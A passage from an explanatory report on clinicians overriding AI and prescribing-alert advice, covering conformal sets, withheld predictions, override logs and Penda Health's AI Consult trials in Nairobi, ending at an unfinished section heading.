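Cresswell and colleagues tested whether conformal sets help people decide. Their 450 participants identified objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of name in sentences. Some had no help, some saw the AI's top three answers, and some saw conformal sets, which were as likely as the top three to contain the right answer. Conformal sets led to the most accurate decisions on all three tasks. On the emotions task, people who saw conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who saw the top three answers. But the AI's top answer alone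 was right 67.2% of the time, so both groups would have been more accurate if they had always accepted it.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) comes closer to separating good overrides from bad ones. About 600 people labelled images from 1,000 categories, some of them distorted by blur, snow or frost. The AI's top answer was always right on the easy distorted images and always wrong on one group of hard ones.

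| | People saw the AI's top answer and its confidence | People saw a conformal set |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer always right | 89.6% correct | 79.5% correct |
| Top answer always wrong | 16.9% correct | 45.1% correct |

Sets helped people avoid the AI's wrong answers but made them less likely to keep its right ones. On the hard images in the second row, people with no AI were right 23.6% of the time, so a wrong answer from the AI left them worse off than no answer. The sets for these images averaged 30 labels, far too many for a busy doctor. On another group of hard images, the sets averaged 91 labels, and people with sets did no better than people with no AI. Over the whole experiment, accuracy was 66% with sets, 63% with a single answer and 41% with no AI.

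*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that conformal prediction does not define the best way to choose from a prediction set. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* offers a sensible rule for lung cancer treatment. If the set contains both "will respond" and "will not respond", the data are not enough to tell which will happen, and the doctor should monitor the patient more closely or order more tests rather than change the treatment.

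### Withholding uncertain advice

An AI can also give no answer when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call selective prediction. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complains that "the software will never say that it doesn't know".

If the AI's confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong, withholding low-confidence advice hides many correct answers. If the AI in the calibration table showed only recommendations with at least 90% confidence, its accuracy would rise from 70.5% to 83%, but it would hide 290 correct recommendations. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, cutting a well-calibrated model's error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of its correct answers.

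People also behave differently when they know that the AI has withheld something. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to decide whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's breathing trouble. They picked out 28 AI predictions that were nearly all wrong. Some clinicians saw these predictions, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" instead.

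| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Diagnosed a condition that was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed a condition that was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the bad predictions brought accuracy almost back to its original level, but clinicians made different mistakes. The rise in missed diagnoses could be chance, but missed treatments rose by a statistically significant 35% compared with no AI. Clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it wasn't. The researchers also already knew which predictions were bad. Real software would have to detect them, and would make more mistakes.

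*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) tested an "auditor", a second model that hid an AI's predictions when they seemed likely to be wrong or uncertain. The team, from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, used emergency department records from Vanderbilt and a Boston hospital. The AI predicted which arriving patients would die or need intensive care, and which departing patients would return within 30 days.

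The clinicians' original decisions came from the records, but their responses to the AI were simulated. The simulated clinicians always accepted a warning if the patient was elderly, took many medicines, had several chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted it 20% of the time otherwise. They never accepted a prediction that a patient was less ill than they had thought. The table gives AUCs for the Vanderbilt patients, with the auditor hiding uncertain predictions.

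| Prediction | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians, all predictions shown | Clinicians, uncertain ones hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or intensive care | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773 |
| Return within 30 days | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |

Hiding uncertain predictions helped where the clinicians were better than the AI, but removed almost all of the AI's benefit where the AI was better. At the Boston hospital, hiding predictions about returning patients was much better than showing them all, but the clinicians did slightly better with no AI.

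Brown and colleagues also checked whether withholding was fair to patients of different races, ages and genders. For each pair of groups, they averaged the gap in the share of real cases caught and the gap in the false alarm rate. If the clinicians and AI together caught 80% of cases in one group and 70% in the other, with false alarm rates of 20% and 16%, the unfairness score would be (10 + 4) / 2 = 7 points.

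The results did not support the worry that the auditor would hide more predictions for groups on which the AI did badly, leaving those patients without its help. With the realistic AI, hiding some predictions was usually fairer than showing them all. Where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, hiding some predictions was at least as fair as having clinicians decide alone. Where the clinicians were more accurate, their decisions alone were either fairer or about equally fair. Hiding predictions because of uncertainty was the fairest of three approaches in four of eight tests, but the advantage was statistically significant in only two.

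The simulation assumed that clinicians treat a hidden prediction as if the AI did not exist, and the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that they don't. If software hid more predictions for one group of patients, any extra missed treatments would mainly affect that group. A hospital should test this with real clinicians before relying on the fairness results.

### Why uncertainty belongs in the record

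Suppose each decision has two options, and doctors override some of the 55% and some of the 99% recommendations in the calibration table. Suppose reviewers later find that the doctors were right in half of their overrides at each level.

Suppose doctors are right in half of their overrides, both when the AI reports 55% confidence and when it reports 99%. At 55%, the AI is wrong 45% of the time, so doctors who chose overrides at random would be right 45% of the time, and being right in half is hardly better. At 99%, the AI is actually wrong 5% of the time, so the doctors' overrides are right ten times as often as random ones would be. A log without the AI's confidence would combine both kinds of override into a single success rate of 50%.

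Overrides at the two confidence levels also need different reviews. Reviewers can learn little from one override of a 55% recommendation, so they should look at many together and check whether doctors improve on the AI's recommendations when it is unsure. They should review each override of a 99% recommendation individually, because either the doctor knew something the AI didn't, which may point to a fault in the system, or the doctor rejected advice that was very probably right.

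The record should keep both the original number and what appeared on screen, because "likely" could mean 56% or 79%. If the AI gave a conformal set, the record should keep all of it. Patient B's doctor would agree with one of the AI's three suggestions by diagnosing heart failure, but would reject all three by diagnosing asthma.

The record should also include advice the AI withheld, labelled as it would be in shadow mode, so that reviewers can check whether it would have helped. If the screen told the doctor that the AI had withheld its answer, that notice may have affected the doctor's decision, which makes comparing the decision with the withheld advice less reliable than in true shadow mode.

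## What have hospitals learned from records of overridden alerts?

Most of the record designs described so far are recent, and few have produced records that anyone has studied. Hospitals have much older records of a simpler kind of disagreement. Since at least 2000, prescribing software has warned doctors about risky drug orders and logged whether they went ahead anyway.

### How a prescribing alert works

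Most prescribing alerts come from written rules, not from AI that learns from data. For example, the software might have a rule to show a warning when a doctor orders a certain antibiotic for a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Hospitals typically get their rules from commercial databases and adjust some of them. When a doctor enters an order, the software checks it against the patient's allergies, other drugs, age and test results, and shows an alert if a rule applies.

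*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes three levels of alert at 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. A level 1 alert warns of a life-threatening drug combination, and the doctor can't continue without stopping one of the drugs. At level 2, the doctor can cancel the order or override the alert by choosing a reason. A level 3 alert appears without interrupting the doctor's work. Hospitals have so many override records because level 2 alerts require a response, which the software stores.

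An alert's level makes a large difference to whether it stops a prescription. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that, at a hospital with a similar scheme, 97% of mandatory alerts stopped the prescription, compared with 54% of warnings and 1% of reminders.

Much of this experience should carry over to AI advisors. Like a safety-net alert, a prescribing alert usually appears after the doctor has written the order, so the log contains the doctor's own first decision. Busy people also probably respond to menus of reasons and frequent interruptions in much the same way whether a rule or a model produces them.

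The methods used to fix alert rules carry over less well to AI advisors. An analyst can read a rule and correct the faulty condition, but a trained model has no single line to correct. Thousands of overrides of one rule all reject the same advice, whereas an AI's advice and confidence vary from case to case. A rule also usually flags a problem with one order, while a language model can propose a whole treatment. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found harmful treatment proposals in 7.8% of the Kenyan clinic visits it reviewed.

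### How often doctors override alerts, and how often they are right

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. The table gives the lowest and highest results from individual studies. "Appropriate" means reviewers, usually pharmacists or doctors, checked the patient's chart against guidelines and found the override acceptable.

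| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Drug not on the approved list | 61–85% | 57–83% |

Doctors override most alerts of most types, and reviewers usually agree with their overrides of alerts about allergies and duplicates. For the other types, reviewers' agreement varies too much between studies for an average to be useful. For example, the 0% for interactions comes from a study of overrides for which doctors had given the reason "inaccurate warning".

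Reviewers' standards also differ between studies. Reviewers within each study agreed closely, but they judged 12% of drug interaction overrides appropriate in one study and 68% in another, even though both studies covered outpatient prescriptions from 2009 to 2011 and had several researchers in common. A hospital would have to use the same criteria to compare its own rate with published ones.

A high share of appropriate overrides can also be a bad sign. In an early study of intensive care at a Boston hospital, doctors overrode 74% of kidney alerts, and 27% of those overrides were appropriate. In a later study there, they overrode 97%, and 88% were appropriate. Between the two studies, the hospital had replaced its own carefully adjusted software with a commercial system, which added alerts about routine doses of potassium and magnesium. The share of appropriate overrides probably rose mainly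 because the new system gave doctors more alerts that they were right to ignore, rather than because their judgement had improved.

More recent override rates are no lower. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined studies of interaction alerts and estimated that doctors override 79.8% of them (confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. EHRIntelligence reports that doctors at one hospital overrode every one of about 42,000 kidney alerts. Of the alerts that recommended a different dose, reviewers thought only 12.5% were worth showing and 90.5% were appropriately overridden.

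Doctors may override alerts less often when the alerts are based on a patient's biology. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, doctors overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts for patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers.

### Whether overrides show alert fatigue

*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override can be a sound response to a duplicate or irrelevant message. Override rates like these therefore don't prove alert fatigue, though they are often taken as proof. To show fatigue, a study would need to find that doctors dismiss a larger share of useful alerts as the number of useless ones grows. O'Sullivan and colleagues found no consistent measure of fatigue across the studies they reviewed.

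Removing useless alerts may not be enough either. The practices that Slight and colleagues studied had already cut many unimportant interaction alerts. Doctors still overrode 60% of the remaining level 2 alerts, and reviewers judged about a third of a sample of 496 overrides inappropriate. Some of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of a dangerous fall in blood pressure. But the sample came from the 62 doctors with the highest override rates, so the typical doctor may have done better.

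### What the recorded reasons are worth

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them, and the software prompted them for a reason each time. For 37.7% of the overrides, the doctor chose the menu option "no overridden reason selected". For another 43.4%, the reason was "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override took place. Doctors typed an explanation in 0.3% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

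The menu caused much of this problem. Options such as "physician addressed" and "physician clinical judgement" recorded who decided but not why, and no option described anything about the patient. A doctor who knew that a patient had taken the drug safely for years would have had to type that in.

The number of alerts made this unlikely. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs doctors ordered for inpatients. Across inpatients and outpatients, about 80% of alerts were about duplicate drugs. A doctor who made up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several duplicate alerts at once.

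Although the explanations were poor, two pharmacists who reviewed 307 of the overrides judged 79.5% of them appropriate. They looked at similar numbers of most alert types, so that figure isn't an estimate for all 4.2 million overrides, but the sample does help show which types were more often overridden inappropriately. Only 43% to 62% of the allergy overrides were judged appropriate, well below the range in Poly and colleagues' review.

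Other hospitals' menus of override reasons vary widely. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) counted 177 different reasons across 10 US sites, with between 3 and 100 at each. The standard list of reasons is meant to solve this problem.

Even a sensible reason for overriding an alert may be untrue. Slight and colleagues checked patients' charts to see whether doctors had done what they said they would.

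| Recorded reason | What the charts showed |
|---|---|
| "Will monitor as recommended" | Doctors did the monitoring in 43 of 121 cases (36%) |
| "Will adjust dose as recommended" | Doctors made the adjustment, or monitored where the alert gave no dose, in 21 of 35 cases (60%) |
| "Patient has already tolerated combination" | Enough time had passed to tell in 63 of 78 cases (81%) |
| "Other", with no explanation | The notes contained a possible reason in 70 of 80 cases (88%) |

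The charts suggest that "will monitor" deserved more suspicion than the unexplained "other", though an auditor who read only the log would have thought the opposite. "Will monitor" is also among the most common reasons in Poly and colleagues' review, so this problem affects a large part of the evidence. A better design would order the blood test automatically when a doctor selects that reason, so that the log would record the order as well as the doctor's stated intention.

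Override records can be more informative when doctors give specific reasons. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. It recommended a specific drug and dose, with the order already filled in. Family doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%). In 89% of those overrides they chose a specific reason, usually that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first.

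Those reasons suggest that the alert appeared too early. It came up when doctors opened the chart, often before they had spoken to the patient. One doctor wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". Others explained that the patient had reacted badly to the drug before, or that a specialist was managing the condition.

The alert still seems to have worked. It was part of a randomised trial in which 49.9% of patients whose doctors received the alert got the recommended treatment or tests, compared with 34.6% of those whose doctors didn't. Blood pressure also fell more in the alert group. Many doctors apparently dismissed the alert but followed its advice later in the visit, so the log recorded an override even though they took the advice.

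### Finding and repairing faulty alerts

The most useful part of an override record may be the angry comments. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital network in Boston, a student reviewing overrides happened to notice that some doctors used the comment box to complain. Nobody was responsible for reading these comments. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then checked whether the complaints were justified in *Cranky comments* (2019).

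Of the 282 rules that had produced an alert over nearly two years, 120 had at least ten comments. For each of these, a reviewer read up to 50 comments and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic. The review found 62 broken rules and 13 that needed improvement, together 27% of all active rules.

A rule counted as "broken" if it had misfired at least once, so some of the 62 may have worked well most of the time. But the reviewers didn't examine the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, so the true number of faults was probably higher.

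Aaron and colleagues describe three repairs in detail. One was to a rule that warned about low or missing potassium results in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug. The rule misfired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed", meaning a damaged sample, where the software expected a number. After the repair, the rule produced 474 alerts a week instead of 977.

Another rule recommended a beta blocker for patients who were already taking one, because the software had filed carvedilol under a different class of drug. One doctor responded to the alert with "You are stupid". The hospital had made several changes to that rule, so nobody could isolate the effect of correcting this error. The last rule recommended blood tests for patients using cyclosporine eye drops, who don't need the tests. Correcting it did not significantly change the number of alerts, though it presumably spared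 a few doctors unnecessary ones.

Aaron and colleagues also looked for a quick way to choose which rules to investigate first. Ranking them by how often doctors left comments was worse than chance, because eight of the top 20 had a fault, while a random 20 would have included about 12. Using a simple list of words and punctuation that suggest irritation raised the number to 16, and using a trained text classifier raised it to 17. Since the comments averaged only 25 characters, the hospital decided to have staff read all of them in a daily email, with the irritated ones highlighted.

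Large collections of comments take a long time to read, and doctors and nurses at Vanderbilt left 85,886 in a single year. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's summaries of 3,919 comments about eight alerts with summaries by two physicians. Five experts rated the summaries without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4's summaries scored 3.4 out of 5 for completeness, and the physicians' scored 2.7. Both scored 4.5 for accuracy and about the same for usefulness, and the experts found nothing that GPT-4 had made up.

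A good summary of override comments can suggest where to look, but someone still has to check the charts. For an alert recommending naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, GPT-4 listed "patient already has Naloxone/Narcan prescription" among the main reasons for overriding. That could mean the rule fails to detect existing prescriptions, or that doctors had prescribed naloxone elsewhere. A summary of common reasons could also leave out the one comment that reveals a rare but dangerous fault. Liu and colleagues tested the summaries but not any repairs based on them. They cite an earlier Vanderbilt programme, Clickbusters, in which staff reviewed alerts by hand and cut unnecessary ones by 15%.

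Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, started from the number of overrides instead of the comments. Their method, developed at the Mayo Clinic, has three steps:

1. Staff rank the alerts by how many overrides each one causes, and look for sudden changes.
2. A panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff discusses why people override the worst ones. Smaller groups investigate any alert that the panel can't explain.
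3. The hospital decides which alerts to change, and who will be responsible for them.

At one hospital, 11 of the roughly 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The alert overridden most often reminded doctors to check a new patient's usual medicines. It appeared if they opened the list of those medicines before the pharmacist had finished with it, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. Four of the eight worst long-standing alerts existed to satisfy regulations, so the hospital couldn't simply turn them off.

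The team fully investigated one alert, which warned that a patient was not under the right infection precautions. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the hospital stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Bedside nurses were dismissing the alert because they thought the infection-control team was responsible for it, not because the software was faulty. The investigators recommended sending it only to that team. They didn't need comments or menu choices to find the problem, but they did need interviews to explain it. Their method also left out drug interaction and allergy alerts, the types most studied elsewhere.

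| | What the review found | Changes | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron and colleagues | 62 broken rules and 13 to improve | Three repairs described | One alert halved; one showed no significant drop; one impossible to measure |
| Liu and colleagues | Main reasons for overriding eight alerts | None tested | Experts' ratings of the summaries |
| Al Wahsh and colleagues | 11 alerts behind nearly half of overrides | One redesign recommended | No before-and-after figures |

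Records of overrides clearly help hospitals find faults. There is much less evidence about what happens after hospitals fix those faults, and none of these three projects measured whether patients were better off.

### Do overrides harm patients?

Five of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review compared appropriate and inappropriate overrides, and all five found more adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine) after the inappropriate ones. For dose alerts, one study found 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. The later intensive care study from Boston found rates of 16.5 and 2.7 per 100, respectively.

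The Boston result is stronger than most because the people who looked for injuries didn't know which overrides their colleagues had judged inappropriate. But the study defined injury broadly. Of the 56 injuries it counted, 52 were only possibly due to the drug, and 36 were changes in the heart's electrical rhythm, which can be dangerous but often cause no symptoms. One patient had a cardiac arrest that may have been related to an override, and died a few days later.

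These comparisons also can't show how much harm the overrides caused. Reviewers call an override inappropriate largely because it exposes the patient to a known risk, so more injuries in that group mainly confirm that the reviewers could recognise risk. To measure that harm, researchers would need a comparison group of similar patients whose doctors accepted the same alert.

Serious harm also seems uncommon. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises an earlier intensive care study that drew on more than 47,000 overridden alerts and identified seven adverse events. In the hospital where doctors overrode every kidney alert, researchers identified five adverse events, four of them after inappropriate overrides.

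The claim that overrides harm patients is therefore too broad. Most overrides that reviewers consider appropriate do no detectable harm, while the minority they consider inappropriate carry several times the risk. It is also unclear how much the alerts themselves help. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes, and *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, which searched for trials up to the end of 2024, describes the effect of interaction alerts on patients as unproven.

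### Which purpose the records serve best

Of the three purposes of a disagreement record, this evidence best supports oversight of the software. Reviewers can find a fault even when some entries are dishonest or incomplete. In a log full of filler like "CCCC", a single comment pointing out that a patient had a potassium test may be enough to find the broken rule.

Accountability requires more accurate records, because a reviewer has to rely on the entry for a particular patient. The chart reviews suggest that reviewers should not rely on these entries, because doctors often failed to do the monitoring they had promised and often had a reason for overriding when they recorded none. The kidney alert itself, rather than the record of overrides, changed what doctors prescribed. None of these studies tested whether showing doctors their own past overrides improved their prescribing.

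Override records can't show when an alert should have appeared but didn't, so hospitals also need to test whether their software warns about known dangers. For alerts that do appear, hospitals would probably find more faults through an optional comment box that someone reads every day than through a compulsory menu that nobody reads.

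## What happened when Nairobi clinics tracked ignored AI warnings?

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, showed clinicians how often they had left an AI's most serious warnings unresolved and how they compared with their colleagues. None of those hospital studies tested this kind of feedback. The clinicians were mostly clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship, and then diagnose and prescribe independently.

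### From a button to a safety net

Penda's AI advisor, AI Consult, removes details that identify the patient from a clinician's notes, then sends the notes to a language model. In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, but that clinicians often skipped the tool when a case seemed familiar. The log therefore probably missed cases where a clinician was confident but wrong.

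When clinicians rated this version's advice, they gave it a thumbs up 99.5% of the time, but *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found that they left their notes unchanged in 917 of 1,469 visits (62%). They acted on 58% of the harmful advice and 22% of the beneficial advice. The gap between those two rates probably makes their judgement look worse than it was, because in many of the most serious cases the AI had endorsed a mistake already in the notes, so a clinician who changed nothing would count as following harmful advice.

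The second version, from January 2025, checks every visit without anyone asking:

1. The clinician fills in a field, such as the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines.
2. When the clinician moves on to another field, the software sends everything written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

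| Signal | Meaning | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green tick | No concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow bell | Moderate concerns | Nothing, but can open the advice |
| Red pop-up | A possible danger to the patient | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

After acknowledging a red warning, the clinician can change the plan or keep it. If the clinician changes the notes, the model rechecks them and may return a different colour.

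*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. The developers first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. They also adjusted what triggered a red warning. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, still did, but the developers relaxed the rule for missing details of the patient's history because it caused too many pop-ups.

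### What the "left in red" rate counts

Penda's managers mainly tracked the "left in red" rate. The AI assesses several parts of a visit separately, including the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment. If the last signal for any of them is red, the visit counts as left in red. When the AI objects to an antibiotic, for example, the visit counts if the clinician keeps it and the signal stays red, but not if the clinician removes it and the next signal is green.

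Korom and colleagues list three possible reasons for a high rate: clinicians may not see the warnings, may not read them, or may read them and decide against the advice. The rate doesn't show which of these happened, and the paper doesn't describe any step where clinicians give a reason. In the study's survey, one clinician complained that the AI kept objecting to injections even after the clinician had written that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. This suggests a fourth possibility, because that visit would count as left in red even though the reason was in the notes.

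Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the clinicians at each clinic and ran it in shadow mode for the rest as a comparison group. This showed how many visits would end in red if clinicians didn't see the warnings.

| | Clinicians who saw the signals | Shadow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Left in red, at the start | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red, after coaching | 20% | 40% |
| First signal red, at the start | 45% | 45–50% |
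| First signal red, at the end | 35% | 45–50% |

The "first signal" rows count visits in which the AI's first check of any part came back red. At first, the warnings made almost no difference. Without the shadow group, managers might have taken the initial 35–40% to mean that clinicians were resolving most serious problems because of the AI.

Penda's managers reviewed the red warnings, found them generally sound, and set out to get clinicians to use them. From March 2025, respected colleagues at each clinic gave weekly coaching. Managers also told clinicians their left-in-red rates and which tenth of their peers they ranked in, and publicly recognised those who used the tool well. The rankings surprised many clinicians. Coaches also asked clinicians who wrote their notes after the visit to write them during it, because a warning is little use once the patient has collected the medicine.

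The rate then fell by about half, but peer comparison may not have caused most of the drop. During the first month, engineers had also fixed a fault that made the signals arrive late, and clinicians had become more familiar with the tool. These changes affected everyone who could see the signals, so the study can't separate their effects.

The table also suggests that much of the improvement came before any red warning appeared. By the end, the two groups differed by 20 points in visits left in red, but they already differed by 10 to 15 points in visits where a first signal was red. Clinicians seem to have learned to avoid the problems that triggered warnings. This could be partly better care and partly clinicians learning what the AI checks for in the notes.

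Not everyone improved. The clinician at the 10th percentile, who left fewer visits in red than about 90% of colleagues, went from a rate of 20% to zero. At the 90th percentile, the rate rose towards the end. Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians had disengaged. A ranking may do little for people who have stopped paying attention, although some clinicians with high rates may have disagreed with the AI more often.

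### Whether clinicians made fewer mistakes

The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. (The paper's group sizes add up to 39,579, and OpenAI's web page lists one of them with two digits swapped, so the published total may contain a typo.) To measure errors, 108 physicians reviewed notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had seen the AI's signals.

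During the coaching period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). These are relative reductions; the paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and either could have been due to chance. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, so the study suggests that the effect grew but doesn't establish it.

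*Editor's Pick*, a commentary from CODEX at the University of California, San Francisco, cautions that unusually high starting error rates and a non-standard measure of errors may have inflated these results. The reviewers also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was about 0.2 for both diagnosis and treatment, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

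OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the reviewing physicians. Seven of its staff are among the paper's authors. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the company also advised on the tool's development. Hiding the groups from the reviewers reduces the risk of bias, but OpenAI and Penda Health both had an interest in a good result.

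The reviewers' ratings also allow a check on whether a red signal means much.

| Final signal | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 21% | 34% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Red | 46% | 68% |

Visits left in red contained more errors. But the reviewers found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits where the diagnosis stayed red, and they found an error in a fifth of those that ended green. For the choice of tests, the colour had no clear relation to errors. A manager could use the left-in-red rate to look for problems across a clinic, but it would be a poor basis for judging one clinician's decision about one patient.

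Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Their answers may also partly reflect whether they got the medicine they wanted, since patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the AI and 13.0 minutes without it.

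### Two deaths and what the log could establish

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven involving clinicians who had AI Consult and five involving those who didn't. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice caused harm. They concluded that in three cases from each group, its warnings might have prevented or reduced harm if the clinician had seen and followed them. The three cases in each group included a death.

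One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The AI produced several red warnings that the heart and lungs needed closer examination, but the clinician never saw them because the AI was running in shadow mode. In this mode, a correct warning about a patient in danger can remain unread in a database. An organisation that uses shadow mode for urgent conditions should consider having someone monitor the most serious warnings.

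The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The AI recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. This clinician was supposed to see the warnings, but the infant died early in the first month, when red pop-ups did not appear reliably and the software did not yet record acknowledgements. Nobody can tell whether the clinician ignored the warnings or never saw them, so this death can't be counted among the cases in which, as Korom and colleagues write in their discussion, clinicians ignored critical alerts.

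Three more reports from the AI group were about mistakes the AI missed, including a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy. Like the hospitals' override logs, the left-in-red rate can't include warnings that the AI should have given but didn't.

### The trial that followed

In April 2025, four days after that study ended, a randomised trial began at 16 Penda clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

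The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned care at a higher level, missed diagnoses and deaths. Physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in decided whether each case counted as a failure. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

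The likely reason is that the trial randomised clinicians instead of patients, and the two groups of clinicians saw very different numbers of patients at each clinic. At Zimmerman, the AI group saw 1,088 patients and the comparison group saw 401. At Pipeline, the AI group saw 90 and the comparison group saw 585. This kind of imbalance can reverse a result, as an invented example with two clinics shows.

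| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| **Both clinics** | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because it treated most of the sicker patients. The adjusted analysis compares clinicians within the same clinic, which removes this distortion. It also allows for differences between clinicians, so a clinician with many patients and poor results has less influence. Agweyu and colleagues give no failure rates by clinic, so nobody can confirm from the paper that this happened.

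The adjusted result deserves more weight, but it doesn't demonstrate a benefit. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, though the number of failures was slightly higher with the AI and only the adjusted odds were lower. It also quotes Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, as saying that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. This trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate.

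In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with the AI had about 70% higher odds of recording each of three things: an appropriate diagnosis, a thorough note and an appropriate treatment plan. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model. But antibiotic prescribing for patients with fever didn't clearly change.

### A thousand red warnings

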